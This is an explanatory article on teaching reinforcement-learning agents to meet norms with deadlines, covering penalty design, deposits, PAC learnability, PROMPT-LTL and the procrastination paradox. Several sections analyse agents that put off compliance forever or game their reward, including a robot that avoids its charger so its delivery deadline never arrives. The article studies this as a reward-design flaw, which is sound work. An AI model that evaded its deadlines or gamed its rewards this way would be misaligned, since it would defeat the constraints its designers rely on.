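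Shaping also doesn't strengthen a discounted penalty. Twenty steps before closing, delivering at once is still worth only 6.1 points more than never delivering, so the robot will prefer an errand worth 7. When the penalty is too small, the robot learns the wrong policy faster with shaping than without it.

If a training run ends while the delivery is pending, the robot must get its deposit back at the last step. Otherwise it loses the deposit for missing a deadline that has not yet arrived.

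Neufeld and colleagues mention potential-based shaping as future work. They note that it has been useful with *reward machines*, automata that assign rewards to transitions, but expect it to need adapting for norms.

### Learning from duties the robot did not have

The designer can also get more training data from each step. Suppose the robot passes through the lobby without a pending delivery just as the office closes. It receives no penalty, but according to the transition table, it would have lost 50 points if a delivery had been pending. The learner can store both versions of the step, and in general one for every automaton state. This technique is called *counterfactual replay*. With two states for each of the robot's three duties, one real step provides up to eight training examples.

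The additional examples are correct as long as the automaton's state does not affect how the environment behaves, so they leave the best policy unchanged. They let the robot learn about missed deadlines while missing fewer of them, but each update still passes the penalty back by only one step. Some combinations may also be impossible, such as a pending delivery with no parcel anywhere in the building, and learning about them wastes time.

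Counterfactual replay suits Q-learning and DQN, which can learn from actions and situations that do not come from their current policy. Standard PPO learns from its own recent behaviour, so it cannot use counterfactual examples directly. The method that coped worse with deadlines in the Pac-Man study is therefore the one that could benefit from counterfactual replay.

### Charging before the deadline

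A simpler idea is to penalize the robot more often, with penalties that grow as a violation gets nearer. If the robot loses one point for each step with a pending delivery, it gets a signal long before closing. But it then loses points for waiting even if it delivers on time, which pushes it to deliver as soon as possible when the norm only requires delivery before closing. A robot with ten steps to spare would turn down a five-step errand worth three points, because the delay would lose it five.

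To avoid this, the designer can penalize the robot only at the moment when it no longer has enough time to reach the office. The robot that went the wrong way would be penalized at step 2 instead of step 7. If the robot's movements are predictable and the designer knows the floor plan and the closing time, this penalizes only runs that end in a violation. Applying the full 50-point penalty at step 2 is stricter than the original rule, because the penalty is discounted less. A penalty of 50 × 0.9⁵ ≈ 29.5 points would leave the total unchanged.

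A different remedy removes the discount from the norm but keeps it for the task. Alcaraz learns separate estimates for violations and updates them towards

min(x, max Q(s′, a′))

where x is −1 if the current step violates the norm and 0 otherwise. This passes the worst result on a path back at full size. If a deadline at step 500 is certain to be missed, the estimate is −1 from the step at which this becomes certain. In a run of limited length, the estimate approaches minus the lowest achievable probability of at least one violation.

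The agent then considers only the actions with the best violation estimates and chooses among them by reward, so no errand can outweigh a missed deadline. But a second violation does not lower an estimate that is already −1, which recreates the problem of the pacifist merchant. Alcaraz introduced the update for another purpose, to stop longer paths from looking worse because a signal repeats at every step. He tested it on six small examples, none of which included deadline duties.

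| Remedy | What it improves | Is the best policy unchanged? | What it requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automaton state as input | Distinguishes open duties from closed ones | yes | The facts at each step |
| Potential-based shaping | Rewards compliance when it happens | yes | A suitable potential |
| Counterfactual replay | Provides more examples of violations | yes | A method that can learn from other policies |
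| Cost for each pending step | Provides a signal before the deadline | no | The automaton's state |
| Charge for the last lost chance | Places the charge near its cause | only if adjusted for the discount | A model of the environment |
| Undiscounted violation estimate | Gives late violations full weight | no | Runs of limited length |

### What a finite amount of training can guarantee

These remedies can speed up learning, but a designer may also want to know how much training is enough. The usual standard is *probably approximately correct* (PAC) learning. The designer chooses a tolerance ε and a failure probability f. With probability at least 1 − f, the algorithm must find a policy whose chance of satisfying the formula is within ε of the best possible. The number of samples it needs is allowed to depend on ε, f and the numbers of states and actions, but not on the transition probabilities,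 which the learner does not know.

Yang and colleagues proved that an LTL formula is learnable in this sense if and only if it is finitary, meaning that a fixed number of steps always determines whether the formula holds.

Their counterexample can be retold with the trolley. A robot stands in a room with two buttons. One sends the trolley back to its bay and the other drops it into a sealed shaft, but the robot does not know which is which. Each button works with probability p and otherwise does nothing. The best policy is to keep pressing the right button, which returns the trolley with probability 1. If the robot has pressed the buttons N times during training and nothing has happened, it can only guess, and a wrong guess means the trolley never comes back. To keep the failure probability at or below f, it needs at least

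N ≥ log(2f) / log(1 − p)

samples. With f = 0.1, this is 16 presses for p = 0.1 and about 1,600 for p = 0.001. As p approaches zero, the number grows without limit, so no number of samples is enough for every possible p.

The same buttons also make the duty never to drop the trolley into the shaft unlearnable. Maintenance obligations that never end are therefore not learnable either. An observer can detect every breach immediately, but breaches may be too rare to appear in training.

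| Obligation | Finitary? |
|---|---|
| Scan the parcel at a pickup at step 0 | yes |
| Deliver within k steps of a pickup at step 0 | yes |
| Keep the parcel cold for k steps after a pickup at step 0 | yes |
| Keep the parcel cold until delivery | no |
| Deliver before closing, weak or strong, with no limit on when closing comes | no |
| Return the trolley at some time | no |
| Any of these duties after *every* pickup, without end | no |
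| Any of these duties in a run of at most T steps | yes |

The theorem's guarantee therefore depends on whether an obligation has a fixed time limit, not on whether it is an achievement or maintenance obligation. Even a "within k steps" deadline loses the guarantee when it applies to every pickup in an endless run.

Yang and colleagues tested several published algorithms for LTL objectives in the two-action environment behind the example, varying p between 0.1 and 0.001. As the theorem predicts, the algorithms needed many more samples when p was small. But the theorem concerns the worst case, so it does not imply that a robot will fail in an ordinary building. It also does not explain the Pac-Man failure, since those agents maximised a discounted sum rather than the probability of satisfying a formula.

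Fixing the length of every run makes all the obligations finitary, but learning from long runs takes many more samples. The survey *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that *PAC learning* in an environment with S states, A actions and H steps per run requires a number of samples proportional to SAH³/ε², up to logarithmic factors. By this formula, moving the end of the run from step 50 to step 500 multiplies the number of samples by about a thousand.

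### Guarantees with discounting or extra knowledge

The negative result does not apply to the discounted violation count. Yang, Littman and Carbin (2023) proved in *Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives Are PAC-Learnable* that an objective is learnable if, for every ε, there is a number of steps H such that any two runs with the same first H steps differ in value by at most ε. Discounted reward machines meet this condition, and a violation automaton with a penalty for each breach can be written as a discounted reward machine.

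If each violation carries a penalty of 1 and ε is 0.01, H is 66 for γ = 0.9 and 917 for γ = 0.99. The objective is learnable because late violations add very little to it. With γ = 0.9, a guarantee to within 0.01 therefore does not show whether the robot will deliver before a closing time at step 500.

The proof also does not provide a practical algorithm, since it shows only that some finite number of samples is enough. It treats every possible history of up to H steps as a separate state, and a robot with 500 positions and four actions has 2,000⁶⁶ possible histories of 66 steps.

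Guarantees for the original, undiscounted formulas need additional knowledge of the environment. If the designer knows that p is at least 0.01, the formula for the two buttons gives a minimum of 161 presses for f = 0.1, so the robot can tell how long it must keep trying. *A PAC Learning Algorithm for LTL and Omega-Regular Objectives in MDPs* (2023) presents a method that uses one additional parameter of the environment and covers all LTL formulas, including the trolley duty. *Reinforcement Learning for Reachability* (2026) lists the parameters that different methods rely on and notes that they are usually unknown: the smallest transition probability, the mixing time (roughly, how long the system takes to settle into its long-run behaviour), and the expected distance to the goal.

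*Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning for Constrained Recurrence Objectives* (2025) gives guarantees on how many samples an agent needs to learn goals that it must reach repeatedly, similar to returning the trolley after every pickup. It assumes a *generative model*, a simulator that the learner can start in any state, so the robot can learn about a rare situation without first having to reach it. A simulator alone does not solve the two-button problem, because the 2022 theorem also applies to generative models.

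An algorithm can also report how good its policy is instead of guaranteeing a particular quality in advance. Yang and colleagues describe a method by Ashok and others that returns a policy and a value of ε when its time runs out, but ε may be 1, which guarantees nothing. *Reinforcement Learning for Reachability* instead sets no fixed amount of training. In each stage, its algorithm improves its estimates of the unknown parameters and computes a new policy from cautious estimates of the transition probabilities. The policy becomes optimal in the limit, and the paper extends this result from reaching a goal to LTL formulas in general. With enough training, a robot that must return its trolley some day will learn the right policy, but the designer cannot calculate in advance how much training is enough.

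## Why would an agent put off compliance indefinitely, and what prevents it?

An agent that has learned perfectly may still leave a duty pending forever. For example, no amount of training will make a robot return its trolley if keeping it is the policy that scores best. An agent might delay for four reasons: it may be earning points for compliance and wait to collect more, it may have no deadline, its deadline may be too unlikely to matter, or it may be able to stop the deadline from arriving.

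### A merchant paid for compliance

In 2024, Neufeld and colleagues explained why the original restraining bolt, which rewards compliance, makes a merchant linger. The merchant starts in a dangerous area, with a rock, a tree and a market ahead. Extracting a resource earns 50 points, and unloading it at the market earns another 100. The norm forbids extracting wood, and the bolt gives the merchant r points for each step of compliance.

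| Policy | Task points | Steps at which the bolt pays r |
|---|---|---|
| Fight the bandits, take only the ore | 50γ² + 100γ¹⁰ | 0 to 9 |
| Fight the bandits, take ore and wood | 50γ² + 50γ⁴ + 200γ¹⁰ | 0 to 9, except 4 |
| Stay and try to escape, in vain, 15 times | −50γ¹⁵ | 0 to 14 |

Taking only the ore beats taking both if r > 50 + 100γ⁶. It beats staying with the bandits if

r < (50 + 100γ⁸ + 50γ¹³) / (γ⁸(1 + γ + γ² + γ³ + γ⁴))

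With γ = 0.9, r must be above 103.14 and below 59.99, which is impossible.

The merchant can also try to escape k times, then fight and finish the journey lawfully, an option the comparison leaves out. This multiplies its task points by γᵏ but adds k steps of the reward r, which is worthwhile for any k if r > (1 − γ)(50/γ⁸ + 100) ≈ 21.6. The upper limit on r is therefore about 21.6 rather than 59.99.

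The lower limit is also questionable. The calculation withholds pay for the wood only at step 4, but under the formula as written, one breach makes every longer trace non-compliant too. If the merchant lost its pay from step 4 onwards, any r above 22.0 would keep it away from the tree. Even then, no value of r would satisfy both limits, though they would nearly meet.

A smaller discount factor γ can open a gap between them. With γ = 0.8 and the reward withheld only at step 4, any r between 76.2 and 79.6 makes the lawful journey best. But Neufeld and colleagues point out that the designer may already have tuned γ to the agent's main task.

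Penalizing violations instead of rewarding compliance removes the upper limit. A merchant that lingers then earns nothing from the norm and only delays its market income. In 2026, Neufeld and colleagues noted that a later deep-learning method by Xiao, Li and Wang still rewards compliance, so its agents tend to procrastinate in the same way.

### A duty without a deadline

Penalizing only violations creates a different problem for the trolley duty, because no step of an endless run counts as a violation. Suppose the robot loses x = 10 points for the time it spends returning the trolley. If it returns the trolley k steps from now, that loss is discounted to γᵏx. With γ = 0.9, the loss is 10 points now, 1.2 points in 20 steps and 0.0003 points in 100 steps. The robot therefore loses less the longer it waits, and loses nothing if it never returns the trolley.

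Without discounting, a return loses the robot 10 points whenever it happens, so never returning the trolley still scores highest. A designer could try to correct this by subtracting 50 points from any endless run in which the trolley stays out. Every return would then be better than none, but all returns would be equally good, however late. The robot would lose nothing by waiting one more step, and if it always did so, it would get the worst result. With discounting, the 50-point penalty would have no effect, because it would come after infinitely many steps.

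This applies only to duties that cost the agent something overall. If returning the trolley earned task points, discounting would make the robot hurry.

### A deadline that may come at any step

Now suppose the robot must return the trolley before its owner asks for it, and that the owner asks at each step with probability h. If the trolley is still out at that moment, the robot is charged r. Let D be the expected cost of deferring until the owner asks. At the next step, either the owner asks and the robot is charged, or nothing happens and the robot is in the same position as before. Therefore

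D = γ(hr + (1 − h)D)

which gives

D = γhr / (1 − γ(1 − h))

Returning the trolley now costs x, so this is cheaper than deferring only if

r > x(1 − γ + γh) / (γh)

For x = 10, the charge must exceed the following values:

| Probability h per step | γ = 0.9 | γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 12.2 | 10.2 |
| 0.05 | 32.2 | 12.0 |
| 0.01 | 121 | 20.1 |
| 0.001 | 1,121 | 111 |

As h falls towards zero, the required charge grows without limit.

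Waiting one step and then returning the trolley costs γ(hr + (1 − h)x), and comparing this with x gives the same condition on r. The owner is equally likely to ask at every step, so a robot that prefers to wait once will prefer to wait every time. The robot therefore either returns the trolley at once or keeps it until the owner asks.

If the closing time is known, by contrast, a robot that can deliver in a single step waits until the step before closing and then compares a cost of x with a discounted charge of γr. It delivers if r > x/γ ≈ 11.1, however far away closing was when it picked up the parcel. If it must commit 20 steps before closing, r must exceed 10/0.9²⁰ ≈ 82. In both cases, the robot puts off the delivery as long as it can, which it is allowed to do.

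### Keeping the deadline away

If the agent can influence the deadline, it may be able to reduce h to zero, which voids the obligation. For example, the robot that must deliver before it next docks at its charger might lose 10 points by delivering. Staying away from the charger might lose it 0.5 points per step, because it has to move slowly to save power. With γ = 0.9, it would lose 0.5/(1 − 0.9) = 5 points by staying away forever.

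No value of the penalty r makes the robot deliver, because staying away from the charger loses it 5 points whatever r is. Suppose the robot would otherwise dock at the next step. If r = 5, it docks and incurs a discounted penalty of 4.5 points. If r = 50, docking would lose it 45 points, so it stays away. Raising the penalty only makes the robot evade its duty instead of violating it, so the violation count falls to zero without a delivery.

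An agent can lose little by stalling, even when a game penalizes it. In Neufeld and colleagues' Pac-Man experiments, some games never reached the 100-point deadline. Each step deducts 1 point, so with γ = 0.99 stalling forever incurs at most 100 points in direct penalties after discounting, whereas the search for suitable norm penalties covered values up to 5,000. If a designer sets a discounted budget for violations instead of penalizing each one, the agent can also delay violations until they are discounted enough to fit within the budget.

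### The button that nobody presses

Researchers who study how idealized agents reason about themselves know a related problem as the *procrastination paradox*, which Eliezer Yudkowsky described. Fallenstein and Soares (2014), in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, give a version with a button. An agent wants someone to press the button and does not care when. At each step it can press the button or do nothing, and if it does nothing, it faces exactly the same choice at the next step. It reasons as follows:

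1. Suppose I do not press the button now.
2. At the next step, I will either press it or have found an argument that it will get pressed anyway.
3. In both cases the button gets pressed, so I may wait.

The same reasoning applies at every later step, so the agent never presses the button.

In the formal version, the agent's default action is to press the button. A component called the suggester may propose a different action, with a proof that its expected utility is at least as high. If the agent checks the proof and finds it valid, it takes the proposed action. To prove that waiting is as good as pressing, the agent has to assume that whatever its next version proves is true. If both versions use the same proof system, that system includes the assumption that whatever it proves is true. By theorems of Gödel and Löb, such a system is inconsistent, so it can prove anything, including that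 waiting is as good as pressing.

An agent that uses ordinary set theory cannot make this assumption about its successor, so it finds no proof in favour of waiting and presses the button. But it also can't approve obviously safe changes to its own program, which is known as the *Löbian obstacle*. Fallenstein and Soares warn that any solution must not bring the paradox back.

The button agent and the trolley robot both face a series of identical steps, and neither one's failure happens at any single step. But the button agent gains nothing by waiting, and it fails because it wrongly expects to comply later. The robot may predict its own behaviour perfectly and keep the trolley because it does better by keeping it. A higher penalty for never complying can therefore change the robot's policy, provided the violation is registered at some step. It won't change the button agent's policy, because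 that agent is convinced it will comply.

The paradox can also arise without formal proofs. *Reflective oracles and the procrastination paradox*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, replaces proofs with an oracle that gives probabilities for what other agents will do, even when those agents consult the same oracle. An infinite series of agents take turns at the button. Each must press it if the probability that a later agent will press it is below 1, and otherwise may press it or not. The oracle can consistently assign probability 1 to a later press at every turn, even though no agent ever presses the button.

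The reason is visible in the equation for "eventually" in temporal logic:

♢α = α ∨ ◯♢α

If α never happens, this equation holds whether ♢α is false at every step or true at every step. The definition of ♢ rules out the second solution, but the conditions on the oracle do not. A commenter on the post compares the agents' reasoning to a proof by induction that lacks a base case. With finitely many agents, the last one would have nobody to rely on and would press the button.

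A Q-learning agent without discounting can also put off compliance indefinitely. Suppose pressing the button earns 1 point and ends the run, while waiting earns nothing. The agent updates its estimate for waiting towards the higher of its two estimates at the next step, where the choice is the same. If the estimate for waiting starts at 5, the higher estimate at the next step is also 5, so the estimate never changes and the agent keeps waiting. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, the estimate shrinks to 0.9, which is less than the 1 point for pressing, so the agent presses the button.

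Discounting also plays a part in one of the partial solutions that Fallenstein and Soares discuss. The solution uses an endless sequence of proof systems, each of which trusts the next only on statements of the form "for every time t, X holds up to t", where a computation can check each case. An example is "up to time t, the AI does not destroy the world". These are safety properties, in the terms used earlier. "Someone will press the button eventually" does not have this form, but a comparison between two discounted sums can, because the rewards after any given time can add only a limited amount. So although discounting gives the robot a reason to postpone a cost, it gives the button agent a reason to press sooner, because that agent values pressing.

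Another partial solution works like a countdown. Each version of the agent trusts only a proof system weaker than its own, and its successor uses that weaker system. An agent that starts seven levels above ordinary set theory can justify leaving the button to its successor seven times, after which it has to press it.

The two problems can also occur together. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz describes a man who must choose between working on a book review and playing the computer game Farmville. If he expects his future self to do the work, he plays now because that is the best option, but that decision gives him less reason to trust his future self. If he expects his future self to play, he also plays now, because there is no point in starting a review that won't get finished.

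### Deadlines the agent cannot move

A clock deadline helps both when a norm has no deadline and when the agent can evade the one it has. For example, "deliver before you next dock" can become "deliver before you next dock or within 200 steps, whichever is earlier". The robot can still stay away from the charger, but it can only put off delivery until step 200 without incurring a penalty. If it can deliver in one step, a penalty of just over 11.1 is again enough. However, the automaton may need up to 200 states to count the steps, and somebody has to choose the time limit. If the lift is out of order for 300 steps, the robot incurs the penalty even though it could not have delivered.

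An event deadline also works if the agent can't influence the event, which Broersen requires of any deadline, and the event is likely enough. A robot can't prevent the owner from asking for the trolley, but if the owner asks only once in a thousand steps on average, a penalty of 1,000 points is too small to stop the robot from putting off compliance when the discount factor γ is 0.9.

The strong reading of a deadline does not by itself prevent indefinite delay, because a robot that stays away from its charger forever never reaches a step that registers the violation. It affects behaviour only if runs end and the designer penalises duties still open at the end. If a run ends with probability 0.05 at each step, the end of the run takes the place of the owner's request, and the penalty must again exceed 32.

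### A deposit on the trolley

The designer can also charge the robot c points for every step at which the duty is pending. Returning the trolley now costs x. Waiting one step and then returning it costs c + γx. The robot therefore prefers to return it now if

c > (1 − γ)x

If the robot never returns the trolley, its total discounted penalty is c/(1 − γ). Comparing this with x gives the same condition, c > x(1 − γ). For x = 10, c must be above 1 if γ = 0.9 and above 0.1 if γ = 0.99. The designer doesn't need to set a deadline or estimate h. The trolley automaton without a reset already penalizes the robot in this way.

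The charge is equivalent to a deposit of d = c/(1 − γ) points, which the robot loses when it takes the trolley and gets back, without interest, when it returns it. If it returns the trolley after k steps, its discounted loss under either scheme is d − γᵏd. The condition on c becomes d > x, meaning that the deposit must outweigh the trouble of returning the trolley. Potential-based shaping is also like a deposit, but it adds interest for each step of waiting, so it leaves the best policy unchanged and cannot stop the robot from putting off the return.

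If the robot receives d points on return, with no deposit beforehand, it has the same incentive to return a trolley that is already out, but also a reason to take trolleys out just to bring them back, much as the merchant lingered for its pay. The deposit can instead discourage the robot from taking a trolley it needs for a job. Suppose a job takes ten steps, requires the trolley throughout and earns 10 points at the end. With γ = 0.9, the reward is worth 3.5 points at the start, but a charge of 1.1 per step has a discounted total of 7.2, so the robot turns the job down. To avoid this, the designer can start charging only once the robot has finished the job.

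A charge c for each pending step can also make the robot act too soon. Suppose returning the trolley costs 10 points now but only 2 points in five steps, when the robot will be passing the trolley bay anyway. Waiting costs about 4.1c + 1.2, which is less than 10 as long as c is below 2.15. A charge between 1 and 2.15 therefore prevents endless deferral and still lets the robot wait for the cheaper trip. But if the robot is sometimes in a distant wing, where returning the trolley costs 50 points, c has to be above 5 to prevent endless deferral there. At that charge, the robot will no longer wait five steps for the cheaper trip.

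### A bound that nobody has to choose

If "eventually" allows too much delay and a fixed deadline is too rigid, "eventually" can be given a stricter meaning. Kupferman, Piterman and Vardi, in *From Liveness to Promptness*, observe that designers often write "eventually" when they mean "within k steps" for some k that they don't know or that would make the automaton too large. Their logic, PROMPT-LTL, adds a *prompt eventually* operator, which a system satisfies if there is a single number k such that the required fact becomes true within k steps in every possible run.

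The difference is small for a plain "eventually" in a system with finitely many states. If the system waits for more steps than it has states, it must visit some state twice, and it could then repeat that loop forever. If the robot and its building have 4,000 combined states and no possible run leaves the trolley out forever, no run leaves it out for more than 4,000 steps.

For more complex formulas, a bound may not exist. Suppose the trolley is in its bay and the robot may take it out once more, at any time, for a single step. On every run, the trolley eventually stays in its bay. But the robot can take it out arbitrarily late, so no bound k holds for all runs.

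Checking a system against a PROMPT-LTL formula is PSPACE-complete, as it is for LTL. To reason about promptness without searching for k, Kupferman and colleagues add an imaginary lamp that keeps switching between red and green. The required fact must become true before the lamp has changed colour more than twice. If the lamp never keeps one colour for more than k steps, the wait is at most 2k. To construct a controller with this method, they only have to require that the lamp keeps changing, because a controller with n states that can delay a change for more than about n steps can also delay it forever.

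The logic is useful for checking a finished policy, but it doesn't identify a violation in any single run that the designer could penalise. Promptness is a property of the whole system because it requires one bound, k, on the wait across all runs. Any single run in which the robot returns the trolley has a bound, namely the time the robot took. No prefix of a run proves a violation either, because k may be larger than the wait so far. Since k can be any finite number, a robot that keeps the trolley for 4,000 steps every time still counts as prompt.

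The environment may also make it impossible to bound an agent's delay. *Promptness and Bounded Fairness in Concurrent and Parameterized Systems* (2019) considers many processes that take turns. If the scheduler can keep a process waiting without limit, nobody can guarantee promptness in general, so the paper assumes a limit on that wait. Likewise, a robot that queues for a shared lift can be prompt only if the lift serves it within some fixed time.

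Ignoring runs that have probability zero doesn't help either. In *Promptness and Fairness in Muller LTL Formulas*, Busatto-Gaston, Oualhadj and colleagues (2024) study requirements that something happen again and again with at most k steps in between. They prove that if a system meets such a requirement with probability 1, it meets it on every run. If the robot's lift fails one time in ten, then over endless trips it will, with probability 1, eventually fail k times in a row, whatever k is. The robot still returns the trolley after every trip with probability 1, but no fixed k limits how many steps that takes.

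### Compliance that loses value with time

In *Discounting in LTL*, Almagor, Boker and Kupferman (2014) object that fixed bounds divide the future into a few zones, whereas the difference between near and far is gradual. Their logic gives each formula a value between 0 and 1 instead of true or false. The discounted operator ♢_η uses a function η that decreases towards 0, such as η(i) = 0.9ⁱ or η(i) = 1/(i + 1). If α is a simple fact that first becomes true after i steps, ♢_η α has the value η(i). On the robot's original trace, the trolley comes back six steps after the pickup, so with η(i) = 0.9ⁱ the value is 0.9⁶ ≈ 0.53. If the trolley never comes back, the value is 0.

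Checking a system means choosing a threshold and testing whether every run reaches it. With a threshold of 0.5, the trolley must be back within six steps, because seven steps give only 0.48. For a simple duty, the threshold therefore reintroduces a fixed deadline. It also makes the problem solvable, because the algorithm can then sort infinitely many possible values into finitely many classes. With exponential discounting, checking is still PSPACE-complete in the size of the formula and the threshold.

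The norm "after *every* pickup, return the trolley soon" has the same value as its slowest return. If the robot once takes 50 steps, the value of the whole run is at most 0.005, and any later return within 50 steps leaves it unchanged. The robot therefore has little reason to hurry after one long delay, which is the same problem as the pacifist merchant's. An average would be fairer, but Almagor and colleagues prove that adding an operator for the average of two values makes some problems undecidable.

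In reinforcement learning, discounted satisfaction favours speed over reliability. *DeepLTL* (2024), which trains agents to satisfy LTL formulas efficiently, notes that for a simple discounted "eventually", its learning objective is exactly the discounted value of the formula. Suppose the robot can return the trolley by a steep ramp in two steps, with a probability of 0.2 that it rolls into the canal, or by a corridor in six steps with no risk. With γ = 0.9, the ramp has a value of 0.8 × 0.9² ≈ 0.65 and the corridor 0.9⁶ ≈ 0.53, so the robot takes the ramp and loses one trolley in five. With γ = 0.99, the corridor has the higher value, 0.94 against 0.78.

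When the probability of success matters more than speed, *DeepLTL* can use *eventual discounting* instead. If only the probability of returning the trolley matters, the corridor is better for any γ, but a robot that circles the building a thousand times first does as well as one that returns the trolley immediately.
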